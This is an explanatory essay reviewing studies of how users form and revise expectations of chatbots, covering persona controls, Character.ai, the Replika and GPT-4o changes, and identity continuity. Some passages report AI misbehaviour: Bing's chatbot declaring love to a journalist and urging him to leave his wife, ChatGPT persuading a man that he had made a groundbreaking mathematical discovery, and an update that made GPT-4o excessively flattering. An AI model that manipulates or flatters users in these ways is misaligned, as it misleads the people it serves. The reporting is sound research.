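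No user can test a chatbot on everything, so people extend what they have seen to what they haven't. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the way they do this the *human generalization function*. Suppose a user cares about question *x* and sees the model's answer to a different question, *x′*. The function gives the user's new belief that the model will get *x* right, and the researchers measure how far that belief has moved:

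change in belief = belief after seeing the answer to *x′* − belief before

Researchers showed people a question and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. Then they revealed how a model had answered another question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such examples across 79 tasks, from mathematics to moral reasoning.

Most randomly chosen pairs of questions produced no change in people's beliefs. For example, a correct answer about a television sitcom did not change what people believed about ability in arithmetic. The changes that did occur were regular enough that a small language model the researchers trained on the examples could predict fairly well which pairs would affect beliefs. It predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

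People seem to judge a language model's abilities as they would a person's. Someone who can do advanced mathematics can almost certainly add, but a language model can sometimes do the harder task and fail the easier one. A version of Meta's Llama 2 correctly worked out an economic quantity, which made people more confident that it could do a sum, but it got the sum wrong. It also kept track of which players had swapped positions in a football team, but failed on a nearly identical problem.

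This can make a more capable model less reliable in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user has ten questions of each type. If the user works out that the first model only does arithmetic, they give it the ten arithmetic questions and get ten right answers. The second model's calculus impresses them, so they rely on it for all thirty questions and get ten wrong answers.

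How much this matters depends on the cost of a mistake. Vafa and colleagues scored the match between people's expectations and a model's answers like this:

score = *y* × *b* + α × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the person's belief that it will, and α is the weight on being doubtful when the model is wrong. A person with a given α should rely on the model only if *b* is at least α ÷ (1 + α). If α is 1, they need to be 50% sure, and if it is 99, they need to be 99% sure. After rescaling so that the highest possible score was 1, the results for four of the eight models were:

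| Model | User who needs to be 50% sure | User who needs to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.388 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched people's expectations best when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered a lot. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. The ranking for high-stakes mistakes is weaker evidence than it appears, because the scores in the last column are very close. The beliefs in this test were also the small model's predictions, not real users' answers, and each was based on a single observed reply. The models are now old, and newer ones fail on far fewer of these questions. Fewer failures would help users but also give them less practice in recognising where the remaining ones are.

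The user asking about ibuprofen is closer to the person who needs to be 99% sure. They have seen the model do good work on an email and a short story, but neither is much evidence that it knows medicine. The ship's doctor may seem more relevant. If he correctly explains how to treat scurvy, the user has some evidence that the model knows about scurvy, and weaker evidence that it knows about painkillers.

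Vafa and colleagues did not give their models personas, so their results don't show how people generalise from one character to another. If people also respond more strongly to a character's mistakes than to its successes, playing a bungling ship's surgeon could lower a user's opinion of the default assistant more than playing a brilliant one would raise it, even when the user asked for an incompetent character.

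## When users choose or change the persona themselves

If users can form a good model of a chatbot that changes character, it should be easiest when they choose the character themselves. Someone who asks for a savage editor knows they asked for one, so they should be able to allow for the harshness.

### Eight sliders

In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave users unusually fine control over a persona. Sixty people, nearly all of whom had used chatbots before, talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with eight sliders beside the chat window. The sliders ran from 1 to 5 and set the chatbot's decency, profoundness, instability, vibrancy, engagement, neuroticism, serviceability and subservience. With every message, the software added the current settings to the prompt, along with a description of how a chatbot with those settings should behave.

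Each participant did three tasks in random order. They set all eight sliders before each conversation, which lasted six turns, and could then move one slider after each turn. People settled on somewhat different personas for different tasks:

| Task | Most common final persona | Share of participants | Traits set high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk through a stressful week before a deadline | Supportive partner | 47% | Serviceability, decency, engagement, vibrancy, profoundness |
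| Make sense of a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich | Supportive partner | 58% | Serviceability, profoundness, engagement, decency |
| Work out how to lead a difficult team | Reliable helper | 58% | Serviceability, decency |

Participants' average trust score was 3.57 for AI in general before the study and 3.85 for this chatbot after it. Because the two scores measured trust in different things, the difference doesn't show that the sliders increased trust. The study also didn't include a chatbot with a fixed personality, which might have scored just as well if it was helpful. Participants described the chatbot in human terms, such as a close friend or a knowledgeable guide, but Jayasiriwardene and colleagues had no earlier measure of how human-like it seemed, so they could not tell whether being able to adjust it made a difference.

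Fifteen of the 60 participants said moving the sliders had little effect. The settings may not have changed the replies much, or these participants may have missed changes that others noticed.

Users can also like or trust a chatbot without being able to predict it. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues never asked participants to predict a reply, but some comments suggest that they would have found it difficult, including one that it was "hard to imagine what the outcome of all sliders together could be". Eight sliders with five positions each allow 390,625 combinations, and participants could try at most six in one conversation. Moving one slider at a time should have made its effect easier to learn, but each reply also answered a new message, so participants could not be sure whether the slider or the message had caused a change.

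Several participants wanted ready-made personalities to start from, and some suggested labels such as "Blunt Expert" to show what a combination of slider settings would produce. Such a label could help users predict the chatbot's tone, because they already know how blunt experts talk. It could also mislead them, since no slider can make the model more expert.

A persona could still affect people who had control over it. One participant, who had chosen the chatbot's settings and could change them, said that it was being hard on them in the leadership task, and that this was affecting how they saw their team and their own ability to lead.

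### Who writes a character

On Character.ai, most users choose a character that somebody else has written. The character's creator must supply a name and a greeting, and can add a longer description of how it should behave. The company's language model writes the replies. A user can pick the god Poseidon, but the creator has already decided whether he is the Poseidon of the *Percy Jackson* novels or the one in the video game *Hades*.

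Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, read 2,078 posts from Reddit forums where people discuss Character.ai. They found that users disagreed about who was responsible when a character did something unwelcome. Some blamed the company, some blamed the character's creator, and some asked the person complaining what they had done to make the character act that way. Some creators included disclaimers in their characters' greetings that they did not fully control what the characters might say.

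Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, found similar theories in a larger set of 22,374 posts, which they sorted with the help of a language model. One user thought a character was behaving oddly because its creator had strong opinions about who the character really was. Another believed other people had trained the site's characters to be domineering by typing in their wildest fantasies.

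Each theory leads to a different prediction:

| Who the user thinks shaped the behaviour | What the user would expect |
|---|---|
| The creator | Another creator's version of the character will behave differently |
| The company | Other characters on the site will have the same habit |
| Other users | The character will change as more people talk to it |
| The user | Writing to it differently will produce different replies |

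One user complimented a character once, and it immediately proposed marriage. Someone who blames the creator might look for a better-written version, while someone who blames the company would expect the next version to propose too. Trying the same compliment on both would help settle the matter. More than one theory could be right, and neither research team tested them. The last theory has some support from the simulated conversations in which chatbots' personality scores moved towards those of their users.

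These posts cannot show how common each belief is. People who write about Character.ai on Reddit are probably more involved with it than most users, and they have less to write about when a character behaves as expected.

### Keeping a character in character

Ma and colleagues report that many users work hard to keep a character consistent. Before a conversation, they write detailed definitions or sample dialogue for the character. During it, they edit, delete or regenerate replies. One user, whose character forgot the plot whenever the story changed viewpoint, wrote a summary every four messages. About 23% of all the posts concerned the expectation that a character should keep track of events. Users' concern with consistency fits the tests in which Character.ai's characters often changed basic facts about themselves in a new session.

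Some failures follow a pattern that users can learn. One user specified that a character was shorter than they were, but the character still "towered over" them. Ma and colleagues suggest that clichés from romantic fiction overrode the instruction. A user who recognises the cliché can expect it to return and plan to edit it out.

Other users compromise or leave. One had specified an hourglass figure with a tummy, got a description that mentioned only curves, and decided this was close enough. Another was enjoying a scene with a character called Levi but closed the chat at once when Levi announced that he was a different character from the same story.

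Regenerating or editing replies can make a character look more consistent than it is. Suppose the character stays in character in 70% of its replies, and the user generates a new reply whenever it doesn't. The saved conversation will contain no lapses, although the user threw away about three replies for every seven they kept. The user may later remember the finished story better than the discarded replies, and anyone else who reads the conversation won't know there were any. An edited line is even weaker evidence of what the character would say, because the user wrote part of it.

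A fiction writer who can fix a reply has little need to predict it. If the ship's doctor gives a feeble line, the writer can ask for another until one fits. This doesn't work for the question about ibuprofen, because the user would have to know the right answer to recognise a bad one. A user who kept generating replies until the doctor said what they hoped to hear would end up worse informed than if they had read only the first.

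### One adviser or several

Another way to make roles predictable is to give each one its own chatbot, so no chatbot has to change its voice. Pinhanez, Candello and colleagues at IBM in Brazil tested this in *Different but Equal* (2018), using a system that gave advice on low-risk investments. They built two versions that gave the same answers. In one, a single adviser called InvestmentGuru gave all the answers. In the other, InvestmentGuru led three specialists, each with its own name and colour, who answered questions about savings accounts, treasury bonds and a type of bank deposit called a CDB.

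In the first study, 33 people used the single adviser and 36 used the team. The two groups did not differ significantly in which investment they chose, how knowledgeable they thought the system was or how much they trusted it. But people who used the team kept closer to the subjects it could handle. In the conversations that the researchers analysed in detail, 47% of their questions were about the three investments and 10% were about other areas of finance, compared with 36% and 17% for people who used the single adviser.

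Pinhanez and colleagues took this as a sign that people could better predict what the team could answer. This is plausible, although nobody made an explicit prediction and the first difference was only just statistically significant. The specialists' names may have worked like a menu, which helps people predict what they can ask about but is little help in predicting what the answer will be. In the second study, one participant explained that because there were three gurus, it had not occurred to them to ask about anything else.

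In the second study, 16 people tried both versions. Most thought the two were equally knowledgeable, but 12 would recommend the single adviser to a friend, often because it was simpler. With the team, they had to decide whom to ask and sometimes type the specialist's name. People may therefore prefer a design that gives them fewer clues about what it can do.

A later comparison, *One Agent Too Many* (Clarke, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024), found a much stronger preference for a single assistant. Nineteen people put questions to four voice assistants, including Alexa and Google Assistant. In one version, they picked an assistant for each question. In the other, software sent the question to all four and read out the most relevant reply. The automatic version scored 86 out of 100 for usability, compared with 56 for the version in which people chose the assistant.

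The automatic version also gave more correct answers (71% against 57%), so people may have preferred it for its accuracy rather than because they wanted a single partner. They also knew too little about the assistants to choose well. Nobody had heard of Adasa, an assistant made by the car company Ford, and only one person knew Houndify, the fourth assistant. In a separate test, Clarke and colleagues had people pick the best of the four assistants' replies to each question. They picked Adasa's for 99% of questions about cars and for none about the weather. Someone who knew this could have used Adasa effectively, but users can't guess it from the name, whereas they can tell from a name like CDBGuru what to ask.

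Both teams tested older systems whose specialists had different knowledge. Specialists that run on one modern language model may differ only in manner and emphasis. A user who takes a question about tablets to "the doctor" instead of "the editor" might then gain little except a more confident tone.

### Several personas at once

In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) propose showing several personas side by side. In their example, a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher all answer the same question, usually with one model behind them. They argue that a single polished answer gives people little reason to think for themselves and hides political disagreement and cultural variety. Seeing several competing answers would force users to compare them.

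This proposal goes against what most people in the investment study said they wanted. But Ghosh and colleagues intend some extra effort, and they note that users also give higher ratings to chatbots that agree with them too much. Preference is a poor measure of whether a design helps people think, but it does affect whether they will use it. The proposal also comes from a review of other research, which did not include a user test.

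Seeing personas side by side could help a user work out which parts of an answer depend on the role. If the Skeptic and the Optimist both mention the blood pressure tablets, the warning probably doesn't depend on the persona. If only the Skeptic mentions them, the choice of persona matters here. Someone who talks to one persona at a time would have to ask the same question again and remember the earlier answers.

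Users may treat four personas played by one model as four independent opinions. Suppose each of four advisers has a 20% chance of wrongly saying that another dose of ibuprofen is safe. If their mistakes are independent, all four will be wrong only 0.16% of the time, but if the mistake comes from a gap in the model they share, all four could be wrong nearly 20% of the time. Agreement between the personas shows that the answer is stable across roles, which is much less reassuring than agreement between four doctors.

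Ghosh and colleagues describe an experiment by Song and colleagues in which several AI agents shifted people's opinions more than one agent did. They recognise that a one-sided group of personas could add to the pressure to conform. They also suggest that personas need to differ substantially but not extremely. Personas that differ only in phrasing may reinforce what the user already thinks, while users may give up comparing personas that have nothing in common and pick one arbitrarily.

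### Role-play without an announcement

Users do not always realise that they have asked for a role. The Bing chatbot's declaration of love in February 2023 came during a two-hour conversation with the journalist Kevin Roose, whom it also told to leave his wife. Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, trace how the conversation got there:

1. The chatbot introduces itself formally as a chat mode of Bing search.
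2. Roose asks how it feels about its rules and what ability it would like to have. After four such questions, its replies become emotional and almost childlike, and it says it would like to see the northern lights.
3. He asks who trained it. It names Alice, Bob and Carol, which are stock names in textbook examples, and invents surnames and anecdotes for them when he asks for more.
4. He asks whether those are their real names. It says no, and complains that they hide their identities from it.
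5. He tells it that he trusts and likes it. It replies that it is called Sydney and is in love with him.
6. He later asks it to go back to search mode and help him buy a rake. It answers in its original businesslike style.

Roose's questions assumed that he was talking to something with feelings and a past, though he never told the chatbot to play a lonely machine that falls in love. A chatbot asked how it feels about its rules can reject that assumption or answer as a character who has feelings. Answering as the character makes another emotional reply more likely.

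A series of small hints can therefore work like an explicit request, even if no single hint would look like one to someone reading the conversation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conversation starts with a weight of 0.95 on the ordinary assistant and 0.05 on a character with feelings, and that each question about feelings is three times as likely in a conversation with that character as in one with the assistant. The character's weight rises to 0.14 after one question, 0.32 after two, 0.59 after three and 0.81 after four.

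Roine and colleagues argue that chatbots keep such exchanges going by affirming what the user says. Improvising actors follow a rule of "yes, and": they accept what a partner offers and add to it, often in a way that creates some tension. Chatbots, on this account, tend towards "yes, and yes". They fall into familiar stories and give the user a part in them. In another case, ChatGPT convinced a Canadian recruiter that he had discovered a groundbreaking mathematical framework, which fits the story of a brilliant inventor and his AI assistant.

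Roine and colleagues say that in most of their cases the user did not experience the conversation as role-play, but they cannot tell whether Roose did. Because they relied on close reading of transcripts, they did not test what would have happened if he had asked neutral questions. A 2023 chatbot may also have been easier to lead than current ones. Still, the change when he mentioned the rake fits their explanation well.

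Users who don't notice that they have requested something will treat the reply as much better evidence than it is. In the earlier example, five unprompted warm replies made it more than 99% probable that a chatbot was warm. If the user had been asking for warmth without realising it, the correct probability would be about 53%. The user could reason perfectly from what they believed about the conversation and still have a poor model of the chatbot.

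The user with the sore back could make a small version of this mistake. After finishing the story, they write, "Doctor, my back is still killing me. Any harm in another ibuprofen?" The user means "Doctor" as a leftover joke, but for the model it is a sign that the scene is still going on. A brisk, certain reply may therefore be only the doctor's manner.

Users can also recognise a role only partly. One Character.ai user in Ma and colleagues' study knew that a character's declarations of love were not real, but said that it sometimes felt as if he really did love them. A person like this might describe the chatbot accurately when asked, yet act at other times on the feeling that the character loves them.

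### Testing what users would predict

None of these studies randomly assigned people to request a change of persona and then had them predict what the chatbot would do next. An experiment could have three groups show the same short story to the same chatbot. The first group would ask it to act as a harsh editor. The second would get an equally harsh review because of a hidden instruction, and the third would get an ordinary review. Everyone would then estimate how likely the chatbot was to mention blood pressure tablets if they asked it about ibuprofen.

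The researchers could ask that question in many copies of each conversation and compare the estimates with how often the warning appeared. If the first group's estimates were as accurate as the third's and more accurate than the second's, knowing about the request would have helped. Asking for the estimates again a week later would show whether they were stable. The researchers could also ask whether people would rely on the reply or check with a pharmacist, since someone whose estimate was badly wrong might still make the safer choice.

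## When the persona changes without the user's request

Researchers have rarely asked users to predict a chatbot's replies, but they can look for evidence of expectations in how users react when a company changes a persona without warning. A user who finds the new manner surprising must have expected something else.

The less likely a person thought an event was, the more it surprises them. Information theory measures this surprise in bits, as −log₂ P(event). If a user was 95% sure of a warm reply, the surprise of a cold one is 4.3 bits. If they thought warmth and coldness equally likely, it is only 1 bit. Strong surprise is therefore good evidence of a firm expectation. Sadness is weaker evidence, because people can miss something they never counted on, such as a café they always thought would close.

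### Three reactions to a change

A user may conclude that a chatbot has changed, that it is no longer the same one, or that they can no longer predict it. These conclusions often come together, but they don't have to:

| What the user concludes | Example |
|---|---|
| It has changed | After an update, the chatbot writes shorter replies. The user still recognises it and knows what to expect within a day. |
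| It is no longer the same one | A company deletes a companion, installs an exact copy and tells the user. The copy behaves just as the original did. |
| I can no longer predict it | A companion is affectionate on some evenings and distant on others, and the user never finds out why. |

Identity continuity is a user's judgement that a changed system is still the same partner. Most research on unrequested changes measures this judgement, or the distress that goes with losing it, but does not establish whether users could still predict how the chatbot would behave.

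### The Replika update

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Its developer removed erotic role-play for all users without warning. Companions that had returned their users' advances now replied, "let's change the subject".

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, treated this as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that lets them compare behaviour before and after. They collected 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about Replika, written in January and February 2023:

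| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts that raised a mental health concern | 0.13% | 0.65% |
| Posts that mentioned a refund | 0.10% | 3.30% |

The share of negative posts rose from about 25% to 38%. It did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general can easily explain the increase.

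The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had labelled as sad. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 linked it to losing the Replika altogether, so at least 20 blamed changes but not loss. A review article, *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, reports that in a survey soon after the update, users who saw a greater change in their companion's identity tended to mourn more and report worse mental health.

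Many of these users had evidently expected their companions to keep responding as before. That expectation was stable and, until February, accurate, but it may have rested on a poor understanding of what the companions' behaviour depended on. Suppose one user thought "my companion loves me" and another thought "my subscription includes romance". In January, both would have predicted the same replies, but only the second had any reason to think that a regulator's order could end them.

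The new behaviour was also easy to learn, since a companion that answers every advance with the same sentence is predictable. A user could have predicted its reply and still felt that the old companion was gone. But some users mocked their Replikas for behaving inconsistently, and the company may have adjusted its filters several times after the first update.

### Cold companions and the way back

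The Reddit posts could not prove that the update caused the distress, so De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps. Each participant imagined an update to their own companion. In one version, the companion thought and acted as before. In the other, it turned cold and rejected the user's attempts to spend time together, but was otherwise the same. Half of each group also read that they could return to the original companion. Participants then rated how much they would mourn, on a scale up to 100:

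| Imagined update | No option to revert | Option to revert |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.48 | 16.15 |
| Companion turned cold | 50.61 | 38.96 |

The option to revert reduced mourning for the cold companion by a little under a quarter, but participants who had the option still mourned the cold companion much more than the unchanged one. They also rated the disruption to the cold companion's identity at 70.05, compared with 22.96 for an unchanged companion with the same option. Disruption ratings for the cold companion were even higher when participants could not revert it.

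De Freitas and colleagues had expected that the option to go back would comfort people who already thought they had lost their companion. The data better fit a different explanation, that people with this option were less likely to see the original as lost. Because the researchers adopted this explanation after seeing the results, it needs another test.

When nothing had changed, offering people a way to return to the previous version made them mourn more. The researchers suggest that the offer made participants suspect a hidden difference. If so, adding a "restore the previous version" button to a harmless update could lead users to look for changes that aren't there and to mistake ordinary variation between replies for proof.

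A further experiment, with 302 companion users, tested updates that made the app more capable:

| Imagined update | Identity disruption | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18.41 | 13.88 |
| The companion understands language and emotion better | 45.69 | 21.42 |
| The companion talks to over 8,000 other users at once and is in love with over 600 of them | 57.24 | 39.97 |

Improving the companion's understanding disrupted its identity a good deal but caused little mourning, so people can accept that a partner has become somewhat different without grieving for the old one. The companion with 600 other loves is an even more useful case because its description includes no change in how it would treat the participant. Someone could predict its replies as well as ever and still feel that it was not the partner they had known.

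Participants only imagined these updates, and the questions drew their attention to identity, which they might not have considered otherwise. In the real case, Replika began on 24 March 2023 to let users who had joined before 1 February return to their original companions. By then those users had lived with the change for seven weeks, whereas participants in the experiment read about the change and the option to reverse it on the same page. The option may therefore have helped real users less, or differently.

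### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

Changes to general-purpose assistants can prompt similar reactions. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and the company temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying customers. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), protesters called the newer models "cold", "robotic" and "soulless", but no published study had tested whether they were right.

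In *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction*, Shang and Liu (2025) searched 22,411 Reddit comments posted around the release for signs of disappointed expectations. Explicit phrases such as "not what I expected" and "used to work better" appeared in 2.23% of comments. Average sentiment fell slightly, from 0.479 to 0.435 on a scale from −1 to 1.

This is weak evidence. Only 937 of the comments came from before the release, and nothing shows that the same people wrote before and after it. AI models did most of the research, and the paper reports finding ten user types in some places and eleven in others. Its test of GPT-5 recorded an average reply length of 8, compared with 1,018 for GPT-4o, which looks more like a technical failure than a terse personality. The 2.23% is also hard to interpret, because a search for fixed phrases misses anyone who expressed surprise differently, and "used to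 work better" could just as easily refer to speed or accuracy as to character.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) provides better evidence from 1,482 posts about the removal. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something like one, 13% expressed dependence on it for work, and 6.3% expressed both. Roughly two thirds therefore expressed neither.

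People who used GPT-4o for work may be the more revealing group. They described learning its quirks, developing ways of prompting it and building routines around its outputs. Knowing its quirks helped them predict how it would handle a request, and the replacement made much of that knowledge useless overnight. Their complaint was more that they could no longer predict the model than that it was no longer the same one, although Lai reports that many posts also described the removal as though someone had taken away a trusted colleague.

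*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which drew on interviews, a survey and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, found that model updates could disrupt a companion's behaviour and that users responded by steering it, for example with written instructions. To restore the old behaviour this way, a user must be able to describe it. If the instructions work, the user probably had quite a detailed model of that behaviour, but they could fail either because the description is vague or because the new model cannot match the old one.

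### Thirty disruptions compared

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looks for patterns across 30 changes that companies made to AI companions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. It classifies each change as high or low in *relational discontinuity*, defined as removing or severely restricting something that supported the relationship.

| Type of disruption | Example | Number | High relational discontinuity |
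|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The companion app Soulmate shuts down | 11 | 11 |
| Limits on the amount of chat, or on how long it is kept | Chai shows only the last 14 days of conversation | 7 | 4 |
| Limits on what users can discuss or do | Character.ai restricts romance for teenagers | 5 | 5 |
| New underlying model | Character.ai introduces PipSqueak 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Feature removed | Replika ends erotic role-play | 1 | 1 |
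| Fewer ways to reach the companion | SpicyChat leaves the iPhone app store | 2 | 0 |

For 19 of these events, the team could analyse Reddit discussions from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it, about 7.1 million posts and comments. Programs labelled each for signs of anxiety, stress, loneliness and other states. To account for outside events that affected everybody, the researchers also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

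After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1% and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 5.8%. These changes are small. If 2% of posts had expressed anxiety before, about 2.2% would afterwards. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%, but this estimate is uncertain enough that the true change could be zero. After the initial rise, stress tended to subside.

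After disruptions with high relational discontinuity, the odds of suicidal expression rose by a further 46% and those of loneliness by a further 35%, compared with other disruptions. Loneliness also rose more when companies offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using the old model. Poor communication made no clear difference at first, but signs of depression then grew faster. Other research suggests that explanations matter. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning before the end of a conversation reduced feelings of loss. They also cite *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), which found that reactions depended partly on what users thought had caused the change and whether they believed it was final.

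The definition of relational discontinuity is awkward for studying persona changes. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI reversed it within days. Do and colleagues rated the update low in relational discontinuity because users kept the same model and features, but they rated the later removal of GPT-4o high. They also rated PipSqueak 2 low, although Character.ai users said it made characters repetitive and inconsistent with their earlier personalities. The results are therefore better evidence about losing access to a companion than about living with one whose character has changed.

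### Who posts and who doesn't

Forum posts can show that a reaction occurred, when it began and what some people felt they had lost. With a good comparison period, they can also link the reaction to a particular event. As with the posts about Character.ai, they cannot show how many users felt that way.

Suppose an update upsets 5% of a hypothetical app's users, and one in ten of them posts on a forum, compared with one in 200 of the other users. Upset users would then write about half the posts despite being only 5% of users. The Replika posts came from 3,784 people, while the app had about 2.5 million active users, or roughly 660 for every person who posted.

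The people who post may also be unusual. De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 members of Replika forums, who on average felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which covered the first 48 hours after the switch to GPT-5, 78.4% of posts in Japanese described an attachment to the old model, compared with 38.2% of posts in English. This could reflect a cultural difference, or just a difference in who posted in each language.

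*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted posts from the #Keep4o movement by theme and found that about 15% described experiences with GPT-4o, while another 15% were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. A user who understood the model well can still post angrily about how the company treated its customers.

Forums are an especially poor place to find users who had no firm expectations. Someone who never formed a clear idea of ChatGPT's manner would hardly notice a change, and so would have nothing to post about. A user who noticed but quickly adjusted might not post either. The surprise in forum posts shows that some people had stable expectations of their chatbot, but those who didn't post may have adapted easily, not cared, or never had a stable model.

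Do and colleagues also caution that they mostly included a change only if it had already caused a documented negative reaction, so their selection favours controversial changes. They add that an increase in anxious language on a forum is not a diagnosis of anxiety in any of its users.

### A familiar face and a familiar memory

An update can keep everything a chatbot knows about a user and change its voice, or keep the voice and lose the memories. Tejwani, Moreno and colleagues (2020), in *Migratable AI*, tested the two separately. Seventy-two people acted out a trip to a job interview and talked to three devices along the way:

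1. An Alexa smart speaker at "home" reminded them of the interview, and learned their name and how they felt about it.
2. A robot receptionist greeted them, learned what they liked to drink and led them to the waiting room.
3. A smart television kept them company and offered them a drink.

For half the participants, the same panda-like face and the same voice appeared on each device. For the other half, the robot and the television had their own looks and voices. The researchers also varied whether each device knew what the participant had told the previous one. Participants then rated all three, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1:

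| Measure | Information carried over | Information lost | Identity carried over | Identity changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (questionnaire) | 0.668 | 0.611 | 0.666 | 0.613 |
| Trust (token game) | 0.497 | 0.329 | 0.459 | 0.369 |
| Competence | 0.721 | 0.647 | 0.719 | 0.649 |
| Likeability | 0.777 | 0.710 | 0.770 | 0.717 |
| Social presence | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.613 | 0.530 |

These differences were statistically significant, except for the effect of information on social presence and the effects of identity on likeability and the token game.

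People who met one familiar agent that remembered them scored higher on both measures of trust than people in any of the other three groups. Unfamiliar agents that already had a person's information could seem sinister, and one participant trusted them less because "they seemed to share all of the information about me". When the agent kept its face and voice but lost its memory, another participant said "it didn't feel that my agent was there".

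An unannounced model update most resembles the case where the information survives but the identity changes. The chatbot still has the user's name, projects and saved preferences, but it talks like somebody else. This may help explain why some users find an updated chatbot unsettling even when it has forgotten nothing. The reverse happens in a new chat without saved memories, where the chatbot sounds familiar but has no information about the user.

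The token game also comes close to testing a prediction. Each participant had four tokens, worth a dollar each if kept and two dollars to the partner if given away, and said how many they expected the agent to give them. The score added the tokens they gave to the tokens they expected and divided by the maximum of eight:

score = (tokens given + tokens expected) ÷ 8

People whose information had carried over averaged about 4.0 tokens on this sum, and the others about 2.6. The score combines generosity with expectation, so we can't tell from it how much of the difference came from people's predictions, and the published results don't include whether those predictions were right. People also spent only a few minutes with each device, far too little time to form the attachments that Replika users described.

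### What makes it "the same one"

Participants in the cold-companion experiment knew that only the companion's warmth had changed, but still rated its identity as badly disrupted. Some features evidently matter more to perceived identity than others. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) proposes a theory of how this might work. The paper is mainly about home robots but draws on evidence from chatbots.

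In Ru's theory, a user forms a mental picture of one particular agent over a long relationship. The picture includes how to recognise the agent (by its voice, for example), what it is usually like, and who it is to the user, including their shared history. After a change, the user compares the new version with this picture. Each feature has a weight, which Ru calls its *identity diagnosticity*. The weight depends on the relationship and can change as it develops.

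A simplified version with invented weights shows why counting features would not work. Suppose an update changes a chatbot's warm manner and nothing else:

| Feature | Weight for a user who wants company | Weight for a user who wants help at work | Survives the update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and picture | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Shared history | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Warm manner | 5 | 1 | No |
| Skill with documents | 1 | 7 | Yes |

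Three of the four features stay the same for both users, but those three account for 5 of the 10 points for the user who wants company and 9 for the user who wants help at work. The first user may feel that a stranger has replaced the assistant, while the second sees the same assistant with a brisker manner.

Ru's own theory is less mechanical than this sum. Strong continuity in one feature might make up for a break in another, and several small changes might add up until the user no longer recognises the agent, even if each one was acceptable. Users might also accept a change more easily if they chose it or believe the company repaired the original instead of replacing it.

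Some of the theory's support comes from research on human identity. In five experiments published in 2014, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols found that when people judge whether somebody is still the same person, they give more weight to moral traits than to any other mental traits. Memories also mattered, especially emotional and autobiographical ones.

These results support unequal weights but don't show what they are for machines, and Ru does not apply the human ranking to them. The results also give no reason to assume that shared history matters most. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied users of Chinese companion services after several providers withdrew or restricted companions under new national rules in July 2026. Some users saved their conversations and rebuilt the companion elsewhere, but the records did not necessarily bring back shared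 memories or familiar ways of interacting. Users also looked for a recognisable way of speaking and a familiar attitude towards them. Yuan and colleagues aimed to interpret these accounts, not to estimate how common such experiences were.

Nobody has yet tested Ru's theory directly, and researchers could easily make it fit the results after the fact. If a researcher infers that warmth had a high weight because a user stopped seeing the agent as the same when it lost its warmth, the weight doesn't explain the user's reaction. A fair test would measure each user's weights before an update and use them to predict who will say that the agent is no longer the same. Ru accepts that it would count against the theory if these weights predicted no better than familiarity, attachment and overall similarity.

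### When the changes keep coming

After a single update, a user's model of the chatbot is wrong until they learn the new behaviour, which they can do if it is steady, perhaps while still missing the old one. Frequent updates make the chatbot harder to predict. As a rough illustration, if a user needs two weeks to learn a chatbot's new habits and the company changes them every 26 weeks, the user's model is up to date about 92% of the time. If the company changes them every four weeks, this falls to 50%.

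Persona drift can cause unrequested changes within a single conversation, and so can a company's routing system. Do and colleagues describe how ChatGPT began redirecting certain sensitive conversations, particularly those involving emotional distress, to different models. Some users complained that this interrupted established conversations. Such routing creates an if-then signature, but users may not see what triggers it.

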